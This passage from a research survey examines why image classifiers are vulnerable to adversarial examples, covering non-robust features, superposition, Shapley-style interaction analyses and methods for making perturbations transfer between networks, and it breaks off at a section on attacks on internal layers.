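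$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if a small adversarial change to the image can stop it from predicting the correct label. The shape of an ear should be both useful and robust. A texture too faint for people to see may predict "cat" very well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

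Ilyas and colleagues proved several theorems about a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. Suppose there are two inputs, with averages of (1, 0.1) for one class and (-1, -0.1) for the other, and the standard deviation is 1 for the first input but only 0.01 for the second. The most accurate linear classifier weights each input by its average in the first class divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1,000. The second input gets the larger weight because it varies so little within each class, even though its class averages are closer together. A typical point (1, 0.1) then scores 101, and lowering the second input by 0.102 is enough to make the score negative, which changes the predicted class.

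In the theorem, adversarial training acts roughly as if every input varied more than it does. Adding 1 to both variances changes the weights to 0.5 and about 0.1, and the attacker then needs a change about ten times as large. But the error rate on unaltered points rises from almost zero to about 15%. Each input in this example has its own dimension, so a classifier can be vulnerable without any feature overlap.

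### Training on altered images

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of the CIFAR-10 training set that contained mostly robust features. They started with an adversarially trained classifier. For each training image $x$, they took an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's last layer of activations nearly matched those for $x$. They then gave the adjusted image the label of $x$. Any pattern the adversarially trained classifier does not use still comes from the unrelated image, so it no longer predicts the label. They repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier to make a non-robust set for comparison.

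They trained new networks on each set and tested them on the original test images. The attacks had l2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
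| Ordinary training, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without any attacks, but it resisted the smaller attack almost half the time. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points. It was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network, so changing the data recovered only part of that network's robustness.

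In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier output that class. They then labelled the image with the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

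| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the harder test because every picture of a given class in that training set has the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would misclassify almost every test image. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs.

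The Restricted ImageNet figures need more careful interpretation. This dataset groups 203 of ImageNet's animal classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. A network that always predicted "dog" would therefore score about 58% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each original class. However, neither relabelled training set favours the label "dog", so the network could not have learned to do this from the label frequencies.

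The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, a perturbation that alters those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the next-class images, then trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

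### Replies and older explanations

In a published reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks. Networks trained on the perturbed images did not learn to classify ordinary images. So at least some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network rather than useful patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. They also see the result as support for their view, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones that contained nothing useful to learn.

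Gabriel Goh examined whether the perturbations also strengthen robust features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues describe this leakage of robust features as real but small in the randomly relabelled set. In the next-class set, the visible objects are strong evidence for the wrong answer, so such leakage is less likely to explain the result.

Goh also noted that the definition covers a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one, which closely resembles interference between overlapping features. Ilyas and colleagues answer that such mixtures cannot explain their results, because a network trained on useless patterns would not classify real photographs correctly. Anyone who attributes vulnerability to overlap has to answer this objection.

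Their experiments also count against an older explanation by Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, who proposed that overfitting tilts the decision boundary towards the data. If the adversarial changes reflected only accidents of how one network fit its data, training a second network on the relabelled images should not have helped it classify unseen photographs, but it did. The proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions cannot fully explain the problem either, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on standard data sets.

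Schmidt and colleagues had proposed a shortage of data as a cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their model, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the input dimension. Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their own account, since a network that discards fragile patterns has less information to learn from and should need more examples.

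### Superposition as the main cause

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition in the network's representation is a major contributor to adversarial vulnerability and possibly the primary cause. Their toy models follow the design of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They measure superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by 20. This approximates the number of stored features per dimension, because the length of a feature's direction is close to 1 if the feature is stored and close to 0 if it is discarded.

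They first varied the amount of superposition across 30 models and measured vulnerability. To do this, they lowered the share of features active in each input from 100% to 10%, since sparser inputs lead to more superposition. Each attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, with an l2 budget of a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and the correlation between the two was about 0.99 when they used the attack from Elhage and colleagues' earlier test.

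Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of feature overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the results against their finding, because sparse inputs leave more ReLU units at zero and give the attacker fewer routes through the network.

The one clear exception to the trend was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, two to a dimension. Only one other feature can then interfere with each feature, so an attacker cannot add up many small effects. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

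Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment, training models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models were also often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

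*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations. Using the same 100 features and 20 hidden units, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, with the weak features representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, the model kept every feature at the two sparsest levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces overlap by removing fragile features, which leaves the model fewer features to store.

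The result is almost built into the design, though. The attacker's budget was roughly 0.9 to 1.4 under these settings, a tenth of the average input's length. No weak feature can exceed 0.2, so the budget was several times what an attacker needed to erase or fake one. Dropping a weak feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. Elimadi acknowledges that the weak features only approximate what Ilyas and colleagues meant, since the model reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can work, but not that it operates in image classifiers.

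The relabelled images remain the hardest result for the superposition account to explain. Gorton and Lewis's brief explanation is that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of parts that are useful in their own right. The pentagon classifier described earlier suggests how this might work. Most of the attack on it changed unrelated inputs, but the attack also raised the target's own input from 0 to 0.14, and a new network could learn from that trace of the real feature. The toy experiments do not test whether a trace this weak could produce 43.7% accuracy on photographs, and the question remains open.

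### ResNet-18 on ImageNet

The true features in a real image classifier are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis could not control the amount of superposition there or measure it directly. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and three with training against l2 perturbations of size up to 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of four stages of each network, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

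The paper calls the model ResNet-18 but gives the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of ResNet-50. ResNet-18's stages have 64 to 512 channels. Either the name or the widths must be wrong, which matters to anyone comparing results by network size.

The autoencoder's error is a proxy for superposition. More superposition means more features to learn and more of them active in each picture, so an autoencoder with fixed limits on both should make larger errors. Inferring less superposition from a smaller error is weaker, because the error can also fall for other reasons. If adversarial training concentrates a layer's activations along a few main directions, a few features will describe them well, whether or not those features overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in overall scale but does not necessarily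 change how the variation is spread across directions. They wrote that they could think of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the error.

A later experiment makes this alternative more plausible, although it concerns a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GPT-2 Small. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained version. A measure that uses no autoencoder also showed that the variation in this version's activations was concentrated in fewer directions. Elimadi treats this as further evidence that the representation had become simpler. This concentration also means that a lower error does not by itself show less overlap.

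Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active for clean and attacked images. At the network's last stage, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for images attacked with the single-step gradient-sign method and 351 for images attacked with PGD. At earlier stages, PGD raised the count by 10% to 40%. On 15 September 2025 they corrected their chart of the ratios between these counts, because a plotting bug had exaggerated the difference.

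The jump to 351 is consistent with PGD working by activating many interfering features. However, an autoencoder may need more features to describe any unusual activation. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. The single-step attack also fools many networks, but it barely changed the count at the last stage.

### A measure based on how evenly a network uses its features

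If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (December 2025). They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many images. From these shares they calculate an effective number of features $F$, and they divide it by the number of neurons $N$:

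$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the network uses all its features equally. Four equally used features give $F = 4$, so $\psi$ is 2 in a layer of two neurons. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. A value of $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. On toy models with a known amount of superposition, the measure correlated with the reference values at 0.94.

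Bereska and colleagues then trained networks against PGD attacks of increasing strength. The effect of this training depended on the difficulty of the task:

- With two classes, the effective number of features rose to as much as twice its starting value.
- With three classes, it often rose under mild attacks and fell under stronger ones.
- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers.

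These tests used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing that are harder to classify. The results shifted towards reduction on Fashion-MNIST, so the number of classes was not the only influence.

Network size also mattered. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with only eight units or eight filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. The researchers describe a regime of abundance, in which a network has room to add features that help its defence, and a regime of scarcity, in which it has to drop some.

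The increases contradict the simple prediction, but they may be weaker evidence against the superposition account than they seem. Each increase is measured relative to the network's value before adversarial training. If $\psi$ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, the network would use more features but still have enough neurons to give each its own direction. Large networks on easy tasks are the most likely to have spare neurons. Bereska and colleagues also advise against reading their counts as absolute numbers, because the counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, so it is hard to say whether a particular increase pushed a network into superposition.

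Gorton and Lewis could also reply that a robust network stores more features but arranges them more safely, as in the opposite pairs of their toy models. That may be true, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test. If the hypothesis is compatible with a robust network having more features, fewer features or the same number, counting features can't test it, and someone would have to measure the overlap between features directly.

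### Do the two ResNet-18 results conflict?

Both groups studied adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, and their results seem to disagree about the later layers.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
| Measurement | Autoencoder error with a fixed number of active features | Effective number of features relative to the ordinary network |
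| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error, read as less superposition | Up to 50% fewer features in early layers, up to four times as many in late layers |

Differences in spare capacity could explain the disagreement. A network with a given number of channels has much less spare capacity with 1,000 classes than with ten, so on ImageNet it should be closer to scarcity and should lose features. Bereska and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the increase in the late layers disappeared when they narrowed the network to a quarter of its usual width.

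The two methods also measure different properties. The effective number of features depends on how evenly a network uses its features over a whole set of images, while the autoencoder's error depends more on how many features it takes to describe a single image. A robust network could use a wide range of features across the data set but only a few in each image, which would raise the first measure and lower the second. The results are therefore compatible on present evidence. Applying both measures to the same networks, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, would show whether the results differ because of the task or the method.

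Neither study shows that superposition causes vulnerability in a real classifier. Both groups changed robustness and looked for a change in the features. Testing the causal claim would require researchers to change the overlap in an otherwise similar network and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do this, and Bereska and colleagues list it as future work.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

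Cammarata helped find one of the examples that convinced much of the field of superposition, but now rejects it as the explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons. In that example, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later recovery. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron recovers the feature from that combination.

Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This matters for the superposition account because Gorton and Lewis attribute the noise-like look of adversarial perturbations to attacks activating many features unrelated to their target. If image networks save space mainly by merging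 related concepts, attacks may have fewer unrelated overlaps to exploit.

The other recent evidence comes from language models. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. In one model, the same neuron promotes the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron whose inputs suggest that it mixes unrelated features can therefore have a single role in the output.

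Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in another language model had one dominant role, though they accept that some are mixed. Owen Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the one that attributes adversarial examples to superposition. The two positions are compatible, because features can overlap elsewhere in a model even if most of its neurons have one dominant role.

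In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little superposition in a transformer's neurons but does expect it in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each block reads and adds to. ResNets have a similar running total, so the argument might extend to them, although Linsefors makes it only for transformers. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) also expect interference in the residual stream, because even perfectly separated features would have to communicate through it and it has too few dimensions.

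Weak activations are a bigger gap in the argument that tidy neurons make networks secure. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but the number they needed still grew. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

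These tests used ordinary text, where weak activations mostly have little effect. An attack limited to small perturbations may depend on them. Suppose 400 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with a target feature, and a perturbation activates each of them at a strength of 0.05. Their combined interference is 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if the target feature were fully present. None of these overlaps would be noticeable in the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so every neuron could appear to respond to a single feature while the network remained easy to fool.

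Researchers could check this with Cammarata's networks by attacking the original and improved versions of InceptionV1 with the same budget, after confirming that the two are about equally accurate. If tidier neurons mean less overlap, and overlap is the main cause of vulnerability, the improved version should be much harder to fool. If both fail equally, either many weak overlaps remain despite the tidier neurons, or the main cause is something else, such as the fragile patterns in the training images. Measuring the angles between feature directions in both versions would help distinguish these two explanations.

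## How do changed pixels work together in an attack?

Nobody can list all the feature directions of a large network, so some researchers study interactions between parts of the input image instead. They cover patches of the image and measure how the output changes. They then compare the combined effect of two patches with their separate effects, and treat the difference as the interaction.

An attack can succeed without joint effects, as it does against the linear score described earlier, where each pixel's contribution doesn't depend on the other pixels. It is less clear how much joint effects contribute to attacks on deep networks, and whether they explain why some attacks transfer better than others.

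### Shapley values and interactions

The arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. For an image, the players are its $n$ patches, and $N$ is the full set of them. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the network's score for a class when it sees only the patches in $S$ and a neutral fill covers the rest. The Shapley value of patch $i$ is

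$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The value of patch $i$ equals the average rise in the score when that patch is uncovered, taken over all possible orders of uncovering the patches one at a time. The values of all the patches add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the score for the whole image minus the score for a completely covered one.

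The interaction of patches $i$ and $j$ in the context $S$ is their joint effect minus their separate effects. Write $S_i$, $S_j$ and $S_{ij}$ for the context with patch $i$, patch $j$ or both added:

$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = \big[v(S_{ij}) - v(S)\big] - \big[v(S_i) - v(S)\big] - \big[v(S_j) - v(S)\big]$$

If the two effects add, the interaction is zero. If the score for "bicycle" rises from 0 to 1 only when both wheels are visible, their interaction is 1. If either wheel alone is enough to raise the score to 1, the interaction is -1, because the second wheel adds nothing.

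The interaction order $m$ is the number of other patches present, and $I^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the average of $\Delta v(i,j,S)$ over all contexts $S$ of that size. The pair's overall interaction is the unweighted average of $I^{(m)}_{ij}$ over all orders from 0 to $n-2$.

Suppose an image has three patches, and its score is 3 when all three are visible and 0 otherwise. With no other patch visible, the order-0 interaction of patches 1 and 2 is 0 - 0 - 0 = 0. With patch 3 visible, their order-1 interaction is 3 - 0 - 0 = 3. The average over the two orders is 1.5. Someone who tested patches 1 and 2 only with the rest of the image covered would find no interaction between them.

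Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, proved that these quantities account for the network's whole output:

$$v(N) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i} \big[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \sum_{m=0}^{n-2} w_m \sum_{i<j} I^{(m)}_{ij}, \qquad w_m = \frac{2}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{m}{n-1}\Big)$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of order $m$, and the last sum counts each pair once. In the three-patch image, the order-1 weight is 1/3, so each of the three pairs contributes 1 and the total is 3, as expected. The weight shrinks as the order rises, so even a large interaction at a very high order may contribute little to the output.

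An interaction's order depends on how much of the picture is visible around the two patches, not on how far apart they are, so even neighbouring patches can have a high-order interaction. Ren and colleagues associate low orders with local shapes and high orders with global ones, but the measure's definition doesn't include this interpretation.

### Attacks on ImageNet networks

Ren and colleagues measured interactions before and after attacks on several convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They used targeted and untargeted PGD, an iterative gradient attack, with an l-infinity limit of 32/255. To make the attacks comparable, they aimed for a similar effect on every image, which for untargeted attacks was a drop of about 8 in the correct class's logit.

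Computing every interaction exactly is infeasible because the number of contexts doubles with each extra patch. The researchers divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches and sampled 200 pairs of patches, with 100 random contexts for each pair at each order. The score $v$ was the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. They filled the patches left out of a context with the average value over different images.

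The attacks mainly changed high-order interactions. In the standard ResNet-18, interactions below order $0.5n$ fell only slightly, while the average at order $0.95n$ fell from 0.01 to -0.059. This means that when nearly all of the picture was present, two patches that had, on average, slightly reinforced each other's evidence for the correct class now weakened it. High-order interactions rose for the class that the network chose instead.

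The next table shows six of the eleven orders that Ren and colleagues sampled. It gives each order's share of the total change across all eleven, and the last column gives that order's approximate weight in the output relative to order 0.

| Interaction order | Standard ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1n$ | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.90 |
| $0.3n$ | 0.8% | 5.5% | 0.70 |
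| $0.5n$ | 2.1% | 9.5% | 0.50 |
| $0.7n$ | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.30 |
| $0.9n$ | 21.9% | 14.4% | 0.10 |
| $0.95n$ | 38.3% | 16.0% | 0.05 |

In the standard network, the change at order $0.95n$ was more than a hundred times the change at $0.1n$. Multiplying by the weights reduces that ratio to roughly seven and makes the orders from $0.7n$ to $0.95n$ about equally important, so high orders still dominate, but by much less. In the adversarially trained network, the weighted change is largest at the middle orders.

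Ren and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to the effect of adversarial training on low-order interactions. For each pair of patches, they took the absolute value of the average interaction across contexts of a given order and divided it by the average absolute value. The ratio is 1 if a pair's interactions in two contexts are +2 and +2, meaning the pair consistently supports the class, and 0 if they are +2 and -2. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low orders, which suggests that their small-scale patterns are more specific to one class.

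Their example is a peacock in a garden. If the network's small-scale patterns are specific to peacocks, an attacker can't easily combine them into the large-scale pattern of a bicycle and has to disturb the small patterns themselves. This explanation fits the measurements, but nobody tested it by making low-order interactions more class-specific without adversarial training and then attacking the resulting network.

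### How much of the pattern comes from the measurement?

Part of the result is almost inevitable, because larger contexts contain more of the perturbation. At order $0.1n$, the network receives only about a tenth of the image and of the perturbation. The clean and attacked versions are then mostly fill and nearly identical, so their interactions can hardly differ much. At order $0.95n$, nearly the whole perturbation is present. Ren and colleagues' theoretical argument for the sensitivity of high orders relies on the same fact. It would apply to almost any change spread over the whole image, whether or not the change disrupted "global" features.

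The decomposition also has a term for each patch on its own, and Ren and colleagues treat the attack's effect on these terms as negligible because a single pixel usually matters little. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many negligible effects can add up. In a linear model, all the interactions are zero, so the attack works entirely through the single-patch terms.

The choice of score can also create interactions. Suppose a network is undecided between two classes, and each of two patches adds 1 to the logit gap in favor of the correct class. The patches' effects on the logit gap are additive, but the logarithm of the correct class's probability goes from -0.69 to -0.31 with one patch and to -0.13 with both, which gives an interaction of -0.19. This interaction comes entirely from the softmax and is larger than the shift in ResNet-18.

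Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, avoided most of this problem by using the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the interaction in the two-patch example exactly zero. Working independently of Ren and colleagues' group, they attacked 50 ImageNet images with an iterative gradient-sign attack at 16/255. In ResNet-18 the interactions again became strongly negative from about order $0.8n$ upwards, and AlexNet showed the same tendency, so the logarithm alone does not explain the shift.

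They also measured images that ResNet-18 had misclassified for other reasons. Unaltered photographs had much the same interactions whether the network classified them correctly or not. Fog weakened low-order interactions and moderately strengthened high-order ones, and Gaussian noise had a similar effect. So strong high-order interactions are not unique to adversarial examples, although attacks produce more of them. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, attacks caused misclassifications while shifting the high-order interactions only slightly, so an attack can evidently succeed without a large high-order shift.

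### Covered patches and large budgets

Every value of $v(S)$ except the one for the whole image depends on how the network handles partly covered pictures, and convolutional networks handle them badly. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet-50 increasingly predicted unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

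Covering a quarter of the image corresponds to order $0.75n$. Lower-order interactions are measured with more of the image covered, when a standard network may not recognize the object at all. Standard and adversarially trained networks may also respond differently to the covering, which would affect the comparison between them.

Fill colour also matters. Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours in a popular method for finding the important regions of an image, and the results for ResNet-50 agreed barely more than random choices would. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with an average value does not necessarily remove information. When Ren and colleagues repeated their ResNet-18 measurement with zeros as the fill, attacks still mainly affected high orders. The main result is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular colour, but both fills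 are flat patches that ordinary photographs seldom contain.

Jain and colleagues greatly reduced this problem for ResNets by retraining them on images with half the patches removed. In a vision transformer, a researcher can instead delete the tokens for the missing patches, so no fill is needed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends deleting tokens because black, noisy and blurred fills can all bias a convolutional network. Sumiyasu and colleagues covered patches even in their transformers, so their transformer results have the same weakness.

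The large perturbation budgets are another limitation. In Sumiyasu and colleagues' tests, a change of one brightness step out of 255 was enough to fool ResNet-18 on 99.6% of the images it had classified correctly. A limit of 16 or 32 steps allows a far larger change, although Ren and colleagues' rule about equal effect may have kept many perturbations below their limit. A perturbation that just crosses the decision boundary may depend much less on joint effects than one that lowers a logit by 8.

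### The pixel-dropout test

If an attack works through high-order interactions, removing them should undo it. Ren and colleagues proved that deleting a random share α of the pixels removes all interactions above an order of about $(1-\alpha)n$ from the average output, while only slightly weakening those well below it. They then dropped random pixels from adversarial images that had fooled a network, filled each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels, and counted how often the network recovered the correct label. For comparison, they used cutout, which blanks out one square, in this case a quarter of the image.

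| Treatment of the adversarial image | Standard ResNet-18 | Standard DenseNet-161 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, 25% of pixels | 7.12% | 11.32% | 23.92% |
| Dropout, 10% of pixels | 19.62% | 27.16% | 22.46% |
| Dropout, 20% of pixels | 35.55% | 46.15% | 33.78% |
| Dropout, 30% of pixels | 44.14% | 56.35% | 39.18% |

The comparison with cutout counts against the explanation. Cutout leaves 75% of the pixels, so no context larger than $0.75n$ remains. Randomly dropping 20% of the pixels leaves contexts of up to $0.8n$, yet it corrected five times as many images for the standard ResNet-18. Something other than the highest remaining order must account for the difference.

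One likely explanation is how the gaps are filled. Filling a one-pixel gap from its neighbours barely alters the visible content, but it replaces the change chosen for that pixel with an average of the changes to its neighbours. A square covering a quarter of the picture, by contrast, may hide the object itself.

The attack also stopped as soon as it succeeded, which left each image only just across the decision boundary. Even in a purely linear model, where pixels don't interact, losing just a tenth of such a perturbation's effect could return the image to its original class. Attacks that continued well past the boundary would be a fairer test, as would a comparison with slight blurring, which weakens the perturbation without leaving out any pixel.

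### Interactions within the perturbation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) treats the pieces of a perturbation as players in a cooperative game and measures their joint effects without covering any part of the image. Removing a piece restores the original pixels, so every test image is a real photograph with at most a small change. The score is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and a positive interaction means that two pieces together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

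For a small perturbation, they showed that the interaction of pieces $a$ and $b$ is approximately

$$I_{ab} \approx \delta_a H_{ab}\, \delta_b$$

where $H_{ab}$ measures how much changing one pixel alters the gradient at the other. If the loss were linear, $H$ would be zero and so would every interaction. A single-step attack ignores this curvature, while the later steps of an iterative attack exploit the way earlier changes have altered the gradient. Wang and colleagues derived from this that iterative attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step ones of similar size. The derivation drops higher-order terms, and it can only be approximate for piecewise linear networks, whose logits bend at the borders between regions and nowhere else.

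Researchers hypothesized that strong cooperation between pieces of a perturbation reflects details of the network under attack, so perturbations with larger interactions should transfer worse. They used two ResNets and two DenseNets to generate perturbations of equal l2 length with different attack settings, then transferred them from one family to the other. Perturbations with larger average interactions tended to be less successful on the other network.

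They then built the idea into an attack, which maximises the usual loss minus a penalty on the average interaction:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \big[\,J(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}(\delta)]\,\big]$$

The average over all pairs has a convenient shortcut:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}(\delta)] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big]$$

The calculation requires only the effect of each piece when added first and when added last. A 16 × 16 grid therefore takes 514 evaluations of the network instead of an astronomical number. In the three-patch example, a patch adds 3 when added last and 0 when added first, which gives (3 − 0)/2 = 1.5, as before.

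Wang and colleagues ran the attacks for 100 steps on ImageNet validation images, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255. The table shows how often the attacks fooled networks that were not used to create them.

| Source network | Target network | PGD | With the interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | 66.6% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception v3 | 29.4% | 56.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | SENet-154 | 44.8% | 72.2% |
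| DenseNet-201 | Inception v4 | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | 9.8% | 29.8% |

These are large gains, and success rates rose with the weight λ. All the rates are for the best of the 100 steps, chosen by leave-one-out validation, so an attacker who had to stop at a fixed step might do worse. When the source was a combination of three networks, the penalty reduced success against one of them from 99.9% to 94.1%, but raised it from 59.1% to 78.4% against Inception-ResNet v2, which was not part of the source. This pattern would be expected if the penalty makes a perturbation less specialised.

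### Does lower interaction cause better transfer?

Wang and colleagues also measured two existing transfer attacks, one that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and one that favours gradients passing through a ResNet's skip connections. On ResNet-34, their average interactions were 0.10 and -0.01, compared with 0.42 for PGD, and both transferred better than PGD. Between these two attacks, the one with the lower average interaction had the higher success rate in 18 of 26 pairings of source and target, across four source networks. Average interaction therefore has some predictive value, but it only weakly predicts which of two good attacks will transfer better.

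The penalty affects more than cooperation because, by the shortcut formula, lowering the average interaction means making each piece more damaging on its own and keeping the attack effective when any one piece is missing. An attack that still works after losing any one piece may transfer well simply because it is redundant. The penalty's incentive to make each piece damaging could also explain why perturbations that Wang and colleagues built from the penalty alone, with no classification loss, still transferred better than random noise.

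The same research group extended the claim in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They argue that twelve transfer methods all reduce interactions, and that high-order interactions transfer worse than low-order ones. They say interactions affect transfer because networks differ in which class they rank second. If the parts of a perturbation work closely together to promote the source network's second-ranked class, the perturbation is less effective against a network that ranks a different class second.

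Sumiyasu and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. They divided their adversarial images into halves with higher and lower average interactions. Among images built on ResNet-18, those with higher high-order interactions transferred better, while for Swin-T they transferred worse. But they measured interactions between visible patches, using the score for the correct class, whereas Wang and colleagues measured interactions between pieces of the perturbation, using the score for a wrong class. A high value on one measure need not mean a high value on the other and, because the scores are for opposing classes, could even mean a low one. Each half also contained only about 25 images, so a single image could change a success rate by about four percentage points.

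## How do attackers aim at a network's internal layers?

The attacks described so far get their gradient from the class scores. An attacker who has a network's weights can just as easily compute the gradient of any internal activation, and can then build an image that produces chosen activations in a middle layer. Most researchers who do this want attacks that transfer better to other networks, on the theory that different networks share features more than the details of their final decision. Others want to destroy the information that a layer passes on, whatever the final label.

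Below, $f_k(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $k$ for an image $x$, $f_{k,j}(x)$ is its $j$-th entry, and $x'$ is the attacked image.

### Copying the activations of another image

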